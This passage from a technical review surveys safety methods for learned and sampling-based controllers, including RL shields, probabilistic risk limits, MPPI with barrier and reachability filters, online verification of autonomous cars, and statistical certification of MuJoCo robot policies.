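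This kind of shield is easy to read and can allow a reasonable amount of risk. However, it enforces only the rules the expert wrote, so it allows any dangerous action those rules permit. The method also does not prove a limit on the number of collisions. It is better suited to catching a planner's occasional mistakes than to supporting a safety case.

### Splitting the model for learned policies

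In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) apply factoring to neural networks that learn by trial and error. They split a POMDP into overlapping submodels and compute a shield for each, which can be done in parallel. Each submodel includes the states just outside its border, so its shield can block a move across the border into a trap. At run time, the robot may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of such actions reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't rule out that two shields might allow no action in common, leaving the robot without a permitted move.

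Each computation could take up to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The sizes below are the numbers of states Carr and colleagues list for each approach.

| Problem | Whole model | Time | Split model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacles, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuelling, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
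| Evading a faster robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

They describe the gain in scale as two orders of magnitude, but where they give the full sizes, the largest model they could shield by splitting it was only 1.6 to 5 times as large as the largest they could shield whole. Sheng and colleagues had already reached 1.2 million states by a similar method, though on a different problem.

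The shields had a clearer effect on learning. Unshielded learners averaged 3,153 safety violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded ones had none. After training, 95% of runs with the split shields succeeded, compared with 40% without a shield. Carr and colleagues divided the models by hand, mostly into quadrants. They suggest that a program could instead divide them by finding groups of states with few connections from one group to another.

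### Limits on the probability of failure

All the synthesised shields so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On the icy grid, the robot can never enter the top left corner, even if it slides only once in a million moves. In one test in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), such a shield allowed only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking policy chose.

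Earlier probabilistic shields were designed to solve this by limiting the risk of each action. They compare an action with the safest one available and block it if it is too much riskier. But small risks add up over a run. If a shield allows an extra 1% chance of a crash at every step, a policy that takes that chance 100 times crashes with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Heck and colleagues show that these shields therefore don't guarantee any limit on the risk of a whole run.

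They also prove that no shield of this kind can block every unacceptable policy without interfering with some acceptable ones. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter a left or a right corridor. In each corridor it can take a safe action or a risky one that always causes a crash, and the overall probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the corridors, whichever it is, is acceptable. The shield has information only about the corridor the robot actually entered, so to avoid interfering with any acceptable policy, it must allow the risky action in both corridors. But then it also allows a policy that takes the risky action in both and always crashes.

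Heck and colleagues propose a shield that enforces a firm limit on the probability of failure but rules out some acceptable policies. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the choices a policy selected. It tentatively allows each choice and computes the highest failure probability of any policy the enlarged shield would permit. If this stays within the limit, the choice remains allowed. In the corridor example, the program might allow the risky action on the left and then have to refuse it on the right.

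The table shows results for policies trained only for reward. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

| Problem | Limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Limit per action | New shield, built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
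| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

On the power-management and smaller drone problems, the per-action shield blocked no actions and exceeded the limit. On the larger drone problem, it happened to stay within the limit and was more permissive than the new shield, but an engineer couldn't have relied on this in advance.

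The program can also build the shield during operation, but it must wait until a run ends before allowing new choices. If it updated the shield mid-run, it could approve the risky action in whichever corridor the robot had entered, and the robot would always crash. The online version was only slightly more restrictive than the one built from logs. In the reported tests, it handled at least 700 decisions per second on models with up to 87,000 states. The method requires a complete model with known probabilities and a controller that can observe the state.

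### Risk budgets and uncertain models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) bound the risk of a whole run by giving the policy a budget. If the permitted probability of failure is 0.5, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. With each action, it must also assign a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, can't exceed the current budget.

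In the corridor example, a policy that takes the risk on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right. If the robot enters the right corridor, only the safe action is available. This shield can accommodate every safe policy without contradicting the impossibility theorem, because the policy must commit to a division of the risk before the robot enters a corridor, and the shields in the theorem do not receive that information.

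Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also drop the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. They try each action in each state of a simulator many times and compute a range for every probability, with 95% confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield uses the worst values in the ranges. With too few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no shield can meet the limit. With up to 20,000 samples per action, the rewards came close to those with a known model. A shield that used only the best estimate of each probability often broke the limit when samples were scarce. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its shield from a learned model.

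An event that hasn't occurred in any sample may still be possible. The method therefore requires as input either the set of transitions that can occur or the smallest probability that any of them can have.

Zero-risk shields are less sensitive to model errors because they don't use the model's probabilities. If engineers are unsure whether a transition can happen, they can include it, which keeps the shield safe but may block more actions. Omitting a possible transition is much more dangerous. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the guarantee ends as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. If the robot on the icy grid could also slide diagonally, a move the shield allows could send it into a hole. Repairing the specification afterward, as in the GR(1) work on the mine pump, helps only if the system survives the unexpected event.

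### Tempestpy

Shields have also been hard to use because the programs that compute them didn't work with the software used to train policies. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) address this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a Python library called Tempestpy. It connects Tempest, their shield synthesis tool that extends Storm, to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. Tempestpy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and the user can then add the shield to the environment with a few lines of code.

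Users normally have to write the model and specify how the learner's observations correspond to the model's states. For a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the software generates the model automatically. These grids can include slippery tiles and other moving agents, which the shield can treat as adversaries.

Pranger and Könighofer tested Tempestpy on a slippery path beside lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while unshielded ones fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where another agent tries to catch the learner, they set the threshold to zero. The shielded learner reliably avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to escape effectively.

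Tempestpy applies its threshold to each action separately. A threshold of zero protects the whole run, because no allowed action adds any risk. A threshold of 0.01, however, lets a policy take a 1% risk repeatedly, the weakness Heck and colleagues identified. If no action meets the threshold, Tempestpy allows the least risky ones. An engineer who needs to limit the risk of the whole run should therefore compute the failure probability of the finished policy with its shield, or use a shield that tracks the total risk. Tempestpy also lists every state of the safety model explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods and automatic models for robotics simulators.

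## Sampled trajectories for fast vehicles, with safety filters

Tempestpy computes shields by listing every state of a finite model, but a racing car's position, heading and speed vary continuously, and its controller may have only 25 milliseconds to choose each action. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) handles such vehicles by sampling many random sequences of steering and throttle commands and simulating each over a short period, often a second or two. It averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those that score better on the controller's objective, then applies the first command of the average and repeats the process. The simulations are independent, so a graphics card can run many at once.

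MPPI only penalizes collisions, so it does not guarantee that the vehicle will avoid them. Many researchers add a filter that corrects unsafe commands. A stricter method for road vehicles checks a whole planned trajectory and lets the car follow it only if a verified fallback exists.

### How MPPI averages its samples

An engineer defines the cost of a simulated trajectory, for example by penalising distance from the goal and closeness to obstacles. If the M sampled sequences have costs J₁ to J_M, sequence i gets the weight

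wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

where the sum runs over all the samples. The constant λ, called the temperature, determines how strongly MPPI favours cheap sequences. At temperature 1, costs of 1, 2 and 10 give weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001. If the three sequences begin by steering 4° left, 2° right and 20° right, the car steers about 2.4° left. At temperature 10 the weights are 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18, so even the expensive sequence has some influence.

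Averaging can turn safe samples into an unsafe command. Suppose MPPI samples two paths around an obstacle straight ahead, one steering 10° left and the other 10° right. If the paths have equal costs, their average steers straight into the obstacle. If the left path has a cost of 1 and the right path 1.1, the average at temperature 1 is still only half a degree to the left.

Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, point out that the average is the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. It is the sequence closest to the samples overall, and no constraint in the calculation keeps it away from obstacles. MPPI usually samples around its previous answer, so a car that has begun to pass on the left will mostly sample paths on the left. The danger is probably greatest when an obstacle first appears.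 Lowering the temperature makes MPPI commit to one side unless the costs are equal, but it also reduces the number of samples that influence the result.

### How many samples are enough

*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) bounds two errors. The first is the distance between the best command sequence and the one MPPI would produce with infinitely many samples. It shrinks to zero as the temperature falls. The second is the additional error from using only M samples, which grows as the temperature falls.

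The bound on the second error requires only that commands and costs have upper limits. Solving it for M gives a sufficient number of samples:

M ≥ 16 × u² × m × N × exp(C²/λ²) / (δ × ε²)

Here u is the largest possible command, m the number of commands per step, N the number of steps and C an upper limit on the cost. With this many samples, the whole sequence is within a distance ε of the infinite-sample answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

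For a car with two commands, each between −1 and 1, and a horizon of 20 steps, the formula gives the number of samples needed for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. That number is about 3.5 million if the highest cost equals the temperature, and about ten billion if the highest cost is three times the temperature.

The formula is far too conservative for practical use. Lei and colleagues simulated a four-link arm moving through a narrow passage, with 5,000 samples and a temperature of 0.1. Leaving the arm where it started has a cost of at least 84, so the formula would require a number of samples with about 310,000 digits. Yet with 5,000, the arm's tip approached the target and stayed near it. A tighter version of the bound replaces the exponential with a measure of how much the low-cost sequences differ from typical samples. Even in the most favourable case, this version requires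 1.28 million samples for the car.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to what affects the error. In the arm experiments, the sampling error fell roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error took four times as many samples. Sampling around a good solution computed in advance also reduced the error.

The bound on the first error requires stronger assumptions. The cost must change gradually with the commands, which rules out a fixed penalty that switches on at contact. There must also be a single best sequence, and sequences far from it must have clearly higher costs. The obstacle with equally good routes on the left and right violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case where averaging is most dangerous.

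Lei and colleagues also prove that under repeated use of MPPI, with a long enough horizon, a low enough temperature and enough samples, the system reaches a small region around its target within a finite time, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. They don't prove that it stays there forever, because every update draws new samples and an occasional bad command remains possible. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system avoids obstacles on the way.

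All of this assumes that the simulator predicts the vehicle's motion exactly. In *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. A simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, but it responded to commands with a lag that the planner's model left out. With 2,048 samples, ordinary MPPI succeeded in 64% of 50 trials. More samples would have made the planner's solution more precise only for the inaccurate model.

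Yoon and Kim's version compares each predicted state with the measured one. As the difference grows, it enlarges the obstacles in the model, penalises collisions more heavily and samples a narrower range of commands. It also raises the temperature, so the planner relies less on cost differences that may come from errors in the model. This version succeeded in 94% of the trials. On a two-joint arm with several modelling errors, it raised the success rate from 56% to 96%.

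### Control barrier functions as filters

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state and is zero or positive wherever the system counts as safe. The barrier certificates that PRoTECT computes offline apply to a system with no input left to choose, whereas a control barrier function restricts which inputs the controller may choose. The condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary of the safe set, but must slow its approach as the margin h shrinks.

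For example, suppose a robot that can set its speed directly must stay at least one metre from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus one metre. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s when h is five metres and up to 1 m/s when h is one metre. If MPPI outputs 8 m/s when h is five metres, the filter reduces it to 5 m/s.

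The filter generally picks the input closest to the requested one among those that satisfy the condition. For many vehicle models, the condition is linear in the input, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

A simple barrier can be useless for a car because a car can't set its speed directly. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 15 metres away and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash even though its distance from the wall is still positive. The usual extension of the barrier condition to vehicles that control their acceleration uses two constants. With values of 2 and 1 per second, the extended condition classifies this state as safe but requires braking at 30 m/s², which the car cannot do.

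The barrier has to describe a control invariant set, meaning a set the system can always stay inside, like a shield's winning region. For the car, distance minus braking distance works because, if this value starts at zero or more, full braking keeps it from falling. In the example it is −25 metres, so the car should never have entered that state. Didier and colleagues object that the barrier functions researchers have combined with MPPI are typically simple distance functions that don't certify control invariance. The filter's theorem may be correct, but it assumes that a safe input exists, which is often the hardest part to show for a fast vehicle.

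### Narrow gaps and exact barriers

With several obstacles, each has its own barrier function, and the smallest value measures how close the vehicle is to danger. An earlier method, GS-MPPI, replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation that is always slightly lower. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) shows that this approximation can rule out a gap the vehicle could safely pass through.

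When two barriers have equal values, the smooth version is 0.693/ρ below the true minimum, where ρ controls the smoothing. In one of the paper's examples, the true minimum in the middle of the gap is 0.606. With ρ = 1, the smooth version is −0.087 there, so the filter treats the gap as blocked. With ρ = 2, it is about 0.26 and the gap is open. Extra samples can't reopen a blocked gap, because the filter corrects every simulated path before MPPI evaluates it.

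Coker and Cui use the exact minimum instead. Its slope can change abruptly where two barriers are equal, so their filter applies the condition to every barrier whose value is close to the minimum. They ran 4,400 simulations with smooth barriers and 550 with exact ones. In 1,050 of the smooth runs, the theory predicted that the gap would be closed, and the vehicle never got through. The exact version passed through gaps that were closed to the smooth one, and none of the 4,950 runs violated a safety constraint. Coker and Cui left out the narrowest circular gap, where the exact version got through in 60% of runs but never reached the goal.

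A larger ρ reduces the loss but can cause numerical errors. On a map with nine constraints, the smooth version had no violations when ρ was 5, 20 or 50, but it had 34 when ρ was 200 and 53 when ρ was 1,000. The exact version had none. A simplified filter that applied the condition only to the lowest barrier also produced violations.

The safety theorem assumes that the filter always finds a solution and that it acts continuously, but a computer updates its commands in steps. Coker and Cui acknowledge that large steps could take the vehicle out of the safe set.

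### Barriers with deadlines

*Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses barriers that change over time to enforce requirements written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose a robot on a line starts at position −2 and must reach position 0 or beyond within five steps. The barrier x + 5 − t, where x is the position and t the number of steps taken, is nonnegative only if the robot is at −5 or beyond at the start, −2 or beyond after three steps, and 0 or beyond after five. A filter that keeps the barrier nonnegative therefore makes the robot meet its deadline.

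The exact condition can be hard to solve in real time, so the filter uses a linear approximation. Zhao and colleagues state that this removes the theoretical guarantee, although they describe an optional way to account for the error.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated Mars rover missions, with 20 trials each. Every completed trial satisfied its specification, while ordinary MPPI always failed on two of the missions. On the hardest mission, methods that only added the specification to the cost succeeded in 55% to 60% of trials and took about 1,060 seconds of computing, compared with 18 seconds for the filtered version. In one trial with limited actuators, the filter found no permitted command and the planner stopped. They excluded this trial from the success rate, but it illustrates the problem with barriers that don't certify control invariance.

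The planner was also too slow for some of these tasks. The hardest mission, for a rover, lasted ten seconds but took 18 seconds to plan, and a five-second quadcopter flight took 15 seconds. In the quadcopter experiment, the team planned each flight in advance, and a simulated quadcopter then followed the plan safely in all 50 trials.

### Reachability-guided filtering

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control invariant set within given constraints. For each state, it finds the input sequence that minimises the worst constraint violation over the entire future. If the best sequence causes no violation, the state belongs to the safe set. The computation also gives an input that keeps the system in the set.

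Like IMPaCT's grid, this requires too much computation as the number of variables grows. For a simple car model with four variables, Didier and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics card for each arrangement of obstacles. They could not compute the set for an eight-variable racing car model that includes tyre slip.

The method, ReSQ-MPPI, therefore uses reachability on the simple model to guide the sampling. When MPPI samples with the simple model, an existing technique called Dualguard replaces any command that would take a simulated car out of the safe set. When it samples with the larger model, being outside the simple model's safe set adds to the cost instead. An optimiser then adjusts MPPI's average to satisfy the constraints, using the larger model if there is one. MPPI also starts its next round of samples from the optimised commands.

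| Simulated task | Optimiser alone | Dualguard | ReSQ-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a cluttered area, 100 runs | 26% succeeded, 71% collided | 91%, 0% | 96%, 0% |
| Racing, simple model, 50 obstacle layouts | 32%, 68% | 96%, 4% | 100%, 0% |
| Racing, eight-variable model, 50 obstacle layouts | 42%, 58% | Not reported | 98%, 0% |

The optimiser alone often got stuck on a poor route, and sampling helped it find a better one. On the eight-variable model, ordinary MPPI never completed a lap with the small number of samples available. The full combination linked MPPI and the optimiser in three ways, and removing any one link raised the collision rate from zero to at least 8%.

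These results don't prove that the eight-variable car is safe. The safe set comes from a simpler model, and the optimiser may violate a constraint, with a penalty, if it finds no better solution. Fifty runs without a collision only establish with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below about 6% for layouts drawn in the same way.

Didier and colleagues also ran ReSQ-MPPI on a real-time simulation of a miniature racing car, which completed ten consecutive laps of one layout without a collision. The controller updates 40 times per second, which leaves 25 milliseconds for each update. ReSQ-MPPI took 20 milliseconds on average but 28 at worst, so a car that needs every update on time would need a faster computer or a shorter calculation.

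### Verifying a trajectory before the car follows it

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, presents a stronger method for road traffic. The method is meant to ensure legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Its verifier works with any trajectory planner, so it could check trajectories from MPPI. If MPPI averaged a left and a right path into one that ran through a parked car, the verifier would reject the colliding part.

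Like the tools that check neural-network controllers, the verifier computes reachable sets, which contain every state a system could reach in a given time. For another car, they cover everywhere on the road it could legally be at each future moment. If that car is driving at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further along after one second. The range grows quickly, so a planned trajectory of several seconds will often cross an area another car might occupy, and a verifier that rejected every such plan would leave the autonomous car barely able to drive.

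Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how a fallback solves this. In each planning cycle, the verifier takes these steps:

1. It receives an intended trajectory from the planner, which usually considers only what other road users are most likely to do.
2. It computes where they could legally be at each moment.
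3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those areas.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.

The car may follow the new plan only if all these steps succeed. Otherwise it continues with the previous verified plan, including its fail-safe ending. The proof of safety uses induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and in every later cycle it has either a new verified plan or the remainder of an old one. This addresses the objection to distance-based barriers, because the car never abandons a verified plan before it has another.

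To decide where the car can remain safe, the verifier uses two distances. The first is the gap needed to stop behind a vehicle that brakes as hard as it can:

v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + v × t

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, v_b and a_b are those of the vehicle in front, and t is the car's reaction time. If both vehicles travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the car can brake at 4 m/s² and the vehicle in front at 5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the gap is about 9 metres. The second gap is the one needed to swerve into a neighbouring lane, which is about 4 metres with the steering limits from the tests. Swerving can therefore allow a later intervention than braking if the neighbouring lane is free.

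### Tests in a BMW and in recorded traffic

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested an earlier verifier of this type on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments in a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them.

One experiment used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The verifier let the BMW follow this planner for seven seconds and then stopped it in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement was also simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these experiments, on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat. The experiments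 show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but the traffic was much simpler than on a city street.

Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019 to find out how often the verifier would intervene in dense traffic. They then ran the verifier on the recordings, treating the driver's current input as the intended trajectory. On average, predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds and planning the fallback took 16.1.

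These results are from the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 verification attempts, 6,056 succeeded and the other 101 would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory. The numbers below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reason for the intervention | Attempts | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
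| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software failing to find a fallback | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified interventions make up 0.9% of the attempts, which is low for a method that considers every legal behaviour. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, with more than four attempts per second, so these interventions would have lasted about 12 seconds in total. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff argue that passengers would not immediately notice this, but a driver following closely behind might. More than half of the unjustified interventions occurred because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules, which engineers could add.

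The proof assumes that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, that measurement errors stay within known limits, and that the car follows its trajectory closely. Engineers can allow for tracking errors by enlarging the obstacles, but that makes the car more cautious.

The guarantee also depends on other road users obeying the rules. The prediction can adjust to a road user who has already broken a rule, but it can't protect the car from every sudden violation. For instance, when the car stays in its lane, the verifier leaves out the vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep their distance. An inattentive driver could still hit the car from behind, and legal safety guarantees only that the car would not have caused the collision.

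Researchers have since applied the same approach to planners that are much harder to analyse. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions. The system checks them against reachable sets and computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the language model being right.

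## SMC-ES: a statistical certificate for simulated robots

Statistical model checking needs only a simulator, whereas the verifier in the BMW needs equations that bound where every vehicle could go and Storm needs a complete model of the states. The method runs the system in many randomly drawn situations, checks each run against the specification and derives a limit on the failure probability, with a stated confidence. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) combines statistical model checking with a training method called an evolution strategy to produce neural-network controllers for simulated robots, together with a statistical certificate.

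### Training on failures

A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. The controller makes no random choices, so the scenario determines everything that happens in a run. A run fails if the robot breaks a safety rule or earns less than a target reward. SMC-ES works in a loop:

1. It draws random scenarios and keeps a small, representative set for training.
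2. It trains a network on this set, looking for one that breaks no safety rule in any of the scenarios, and records the network's lowest reward.
3. It tests the network on new random scenarios, with a target slightly below that lowest reward.
4. If any run fails, it adds failed scenarios to the training set and returns to step 2. If none fails, it returns the network and the target as a certified pair.

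The evolution strategy in step 2 treats the simulator as a black box. It adds a random vector to the network's parameters, subtracts the same vector from the original parameters, and simulates both versions. It then moves the parameters towards the version with the better score, by an amount that depends on the difference in scores. For a network with a single parameter of 2.0, it might try 2.1 and 1.9. If 2.1 scores 50 and 1.9 scores 46, it raises the parameter. A real network has thousands of parameters, so each step averages over many random vectors. Hundreds of processors can share the simulations.

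The score is the reward minus a penalty for breaking safety rules, and the program adjusts this penalty during training. To save time, each step uses only the scenarios in which the current network does worst. After a failed test, the program also switches from optimizing average performance to optimizing worst-case performance and takes smaller steps.

CPLUS similarly learns from counterexamples found by a checker, Storm, but Storm accounts for every path in the model, whereas this test covers only the scenarios it draws. The loop may also never succeed. Curcio and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide whether a suitable controller exists for systems this general, so the program stops when it has used its computing budget.

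### How many clean trials

Suppose a controller fails with a probability greater than ε. The probability that it nevertheless succeeds in N independent trials is less than (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who wants that probability to be at most δ therefore needs (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

where the inequality changes direction because ln(1 − ε) is negative. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the result is 458.2, so 459 clean trials show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%.

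| Failure probability at most | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 138,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 138 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of trials, while making the failure limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

SMC-ES takes its statistical theorem from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (2025). In that paper, Esposito, Leva and colleagues applied the theorem to an industrial model with 1,276 equations and found certified designs within a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

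To pass reliably, a controller has to fail much less often than the limit allows. One that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 1% chance of completing 459 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1% the chance is 63%, and at 0.01% it is 96%. By the same calculation, a controller would have to fail only about once in a billion runs to have a good chance of earning a certificate for one failure in ten million.

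### Testing one policy after another

The calculation assumes a single test, but SMC-ES tests a new policy after every round of training and returns the first one that passes. Each bad policy tested increases the chance that one will pass. If 20 policies in a row each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of them passes a 459-trial test is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

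The theorem, as Curcio and colleagues state it, covers one test of one fixed property, here a particular policy and reward target. Their proof that SMC-ES is correct applies the theorem only to the last test, and the algorithm uses the same δ in every round. Each test draws new scenarios, so the failures in the training set don't bias the next result, but the proof doesn't account for the number of tests.

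A simple correction is to require more confidence in later rounds. If round k uses δ/(k(k + 1)) instead of δ, the error probabilities add up to at most δ no matter how many rounds there are. The twentieth test would then need 1,060 clean trials instead of 459, which is little extra computation compared with training.

The published certificates are probably valid even without this correction. Curcio and colleagues report that a certificate required well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs. A policy that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so even after 200 rounds the total probability of certifying a bad policy would be below 1%. This assumes that every round used a test of that length.

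### Results in the MuJoCo simulator

Curcio and colleagues used robots from standard benchmarks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ε and δ both set to 1%. In the four main tasks, a robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling or reaching another unsafe state. The table compares the certified reward with the highest average reward among ten other learning methods. It also shows how many pretrained policies from the public collection RL Baselines3 Zoo passed the same safety test.

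| Task | SMC-ES, certified reward | Best other method, average reward | Public policies that passed | SMC-ES training time | Same work on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 0 of 4 | 16.6 hours | 10,911 hours |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 | 1 of 7 | 8.7 hours | 5,754 hours |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 | 1 of 7 | 8.1 hours | 3,205 hours |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 | 4 of 7 | 7.5 hours | 2,891 hours |

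The Humanoid result is impressive because the comparison favours the other methods. Their scores are averages over five to ten random seeds, taken near the peak of training, whereas the certificate requires at least 99% of runs to reach 12,240. On the Ant task, though, the best of the other methods scored over 50% more.

Only six of the 25 public policies passed, even though they had no reward target to meet. However, a policy can fail this test and still fall in less than 1% of runs. For example, a policy that falls in one of every 200 runs on average has a less than 1% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a fall. The test therefore shows that the other 19 policies sometimes reach an unsafe state, but not how often.

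In a second set of tasks, six robots had to obey a speed limit although the reward encouraged them to go faster. SMC-ES produced a certified controller for each robot, with no violations in the final test. By comparison, eight learning methods designed to limit violations averaged zero violations in only two of 48 cases. Obeying the limit reduced the Humanoid's certified reward to 6,288. Curcio and colleagues also repeated all the tasks with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors. The certified reward fell to 10,978 on the original Humanoid task and by 27% on Walker2d.

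Training the Humanoid controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, which would have taken a single processor about 15 months. The other methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card. Most of the extra computation probably comes from the evolution strategy, which needs a very large number of simulations, rather than the certificate, whose final test takes little more than 1,000 runs. An engineer could therefore train a controller with a method that needs less computation and apply the same test, as Curcio and colleagues did with the public policies, but would need a way to improve the controller if it failed.

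Adding processors saves less time as their number grows. On a lighter task, going from 512 to 1,024 processors reduced the time only from 1.36 to 1.02 hours, because the machines spent a larger share of that time exchanging network parameters. Curcio and colleagues expect a known technique to remove much of this delay by having each machine reconstruct the random changes from a shared seed.

### What the certificate covers

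The certificate for the Humanoid establishes with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios end in a fall or a reward below 12,240, which would allow ten falls in 1,000 runs. This is much weaker than what Curcio and colleagues claim when they call their controllers formally verified and write that the Humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". Even 1,000 runs without a failure would only support a limit of 0.46% at that confidence, or about one failure in 220 runs. The real rate may be far lower, but random testing can't rule out failure entirely, whereas a proof in KeYmaera X does so for every run of its model.

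The certificate covers only starting states that the simulator draws by default, in runs with a fixed time limit. It doesn't cover a Humanoid that starts in an unusual posture or one that would fall just after the run ends. In the version without noise, only the starting state varies between runs.

In a later paper, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) made the set of starting states part of the result. Their program begins with an ellipsoid of states that a mathematical analysis of a simplified model has shown to be safe. Each time a controller passes the test, the program enlarges the ellipsoid and trains again, and it stops when it can no longer verify a larger one. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for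 a quadrotor.

These figures appear to compare volumes, which grow quickly with the number of variables. If so, the regions for the cart, which has four variables, and the quadrotor, which has twelve, would both extend only about 57% further in each direction. The larger regions also have only a statistical guarantee, whereas the original ones have a proof that holds if the modelling assumptions do.

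The test draws starting states evenly from the ellipsoid, and in twelve dimensions nearly all the volume is close to the surface. The central part, an ellipsoid half as wide, contains only 0.02% of the volume. The quadrotor could therefore crash from every starting state there and still satisfy a 1% limit. This is unlikely, because those states are closest to the target and should be the easiest. But if a real quadrotor usually starts near the centre, its risk could differ greatly from the certified figure, which is an average over the whole ellipsoid.

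### Collisions too rare to sample

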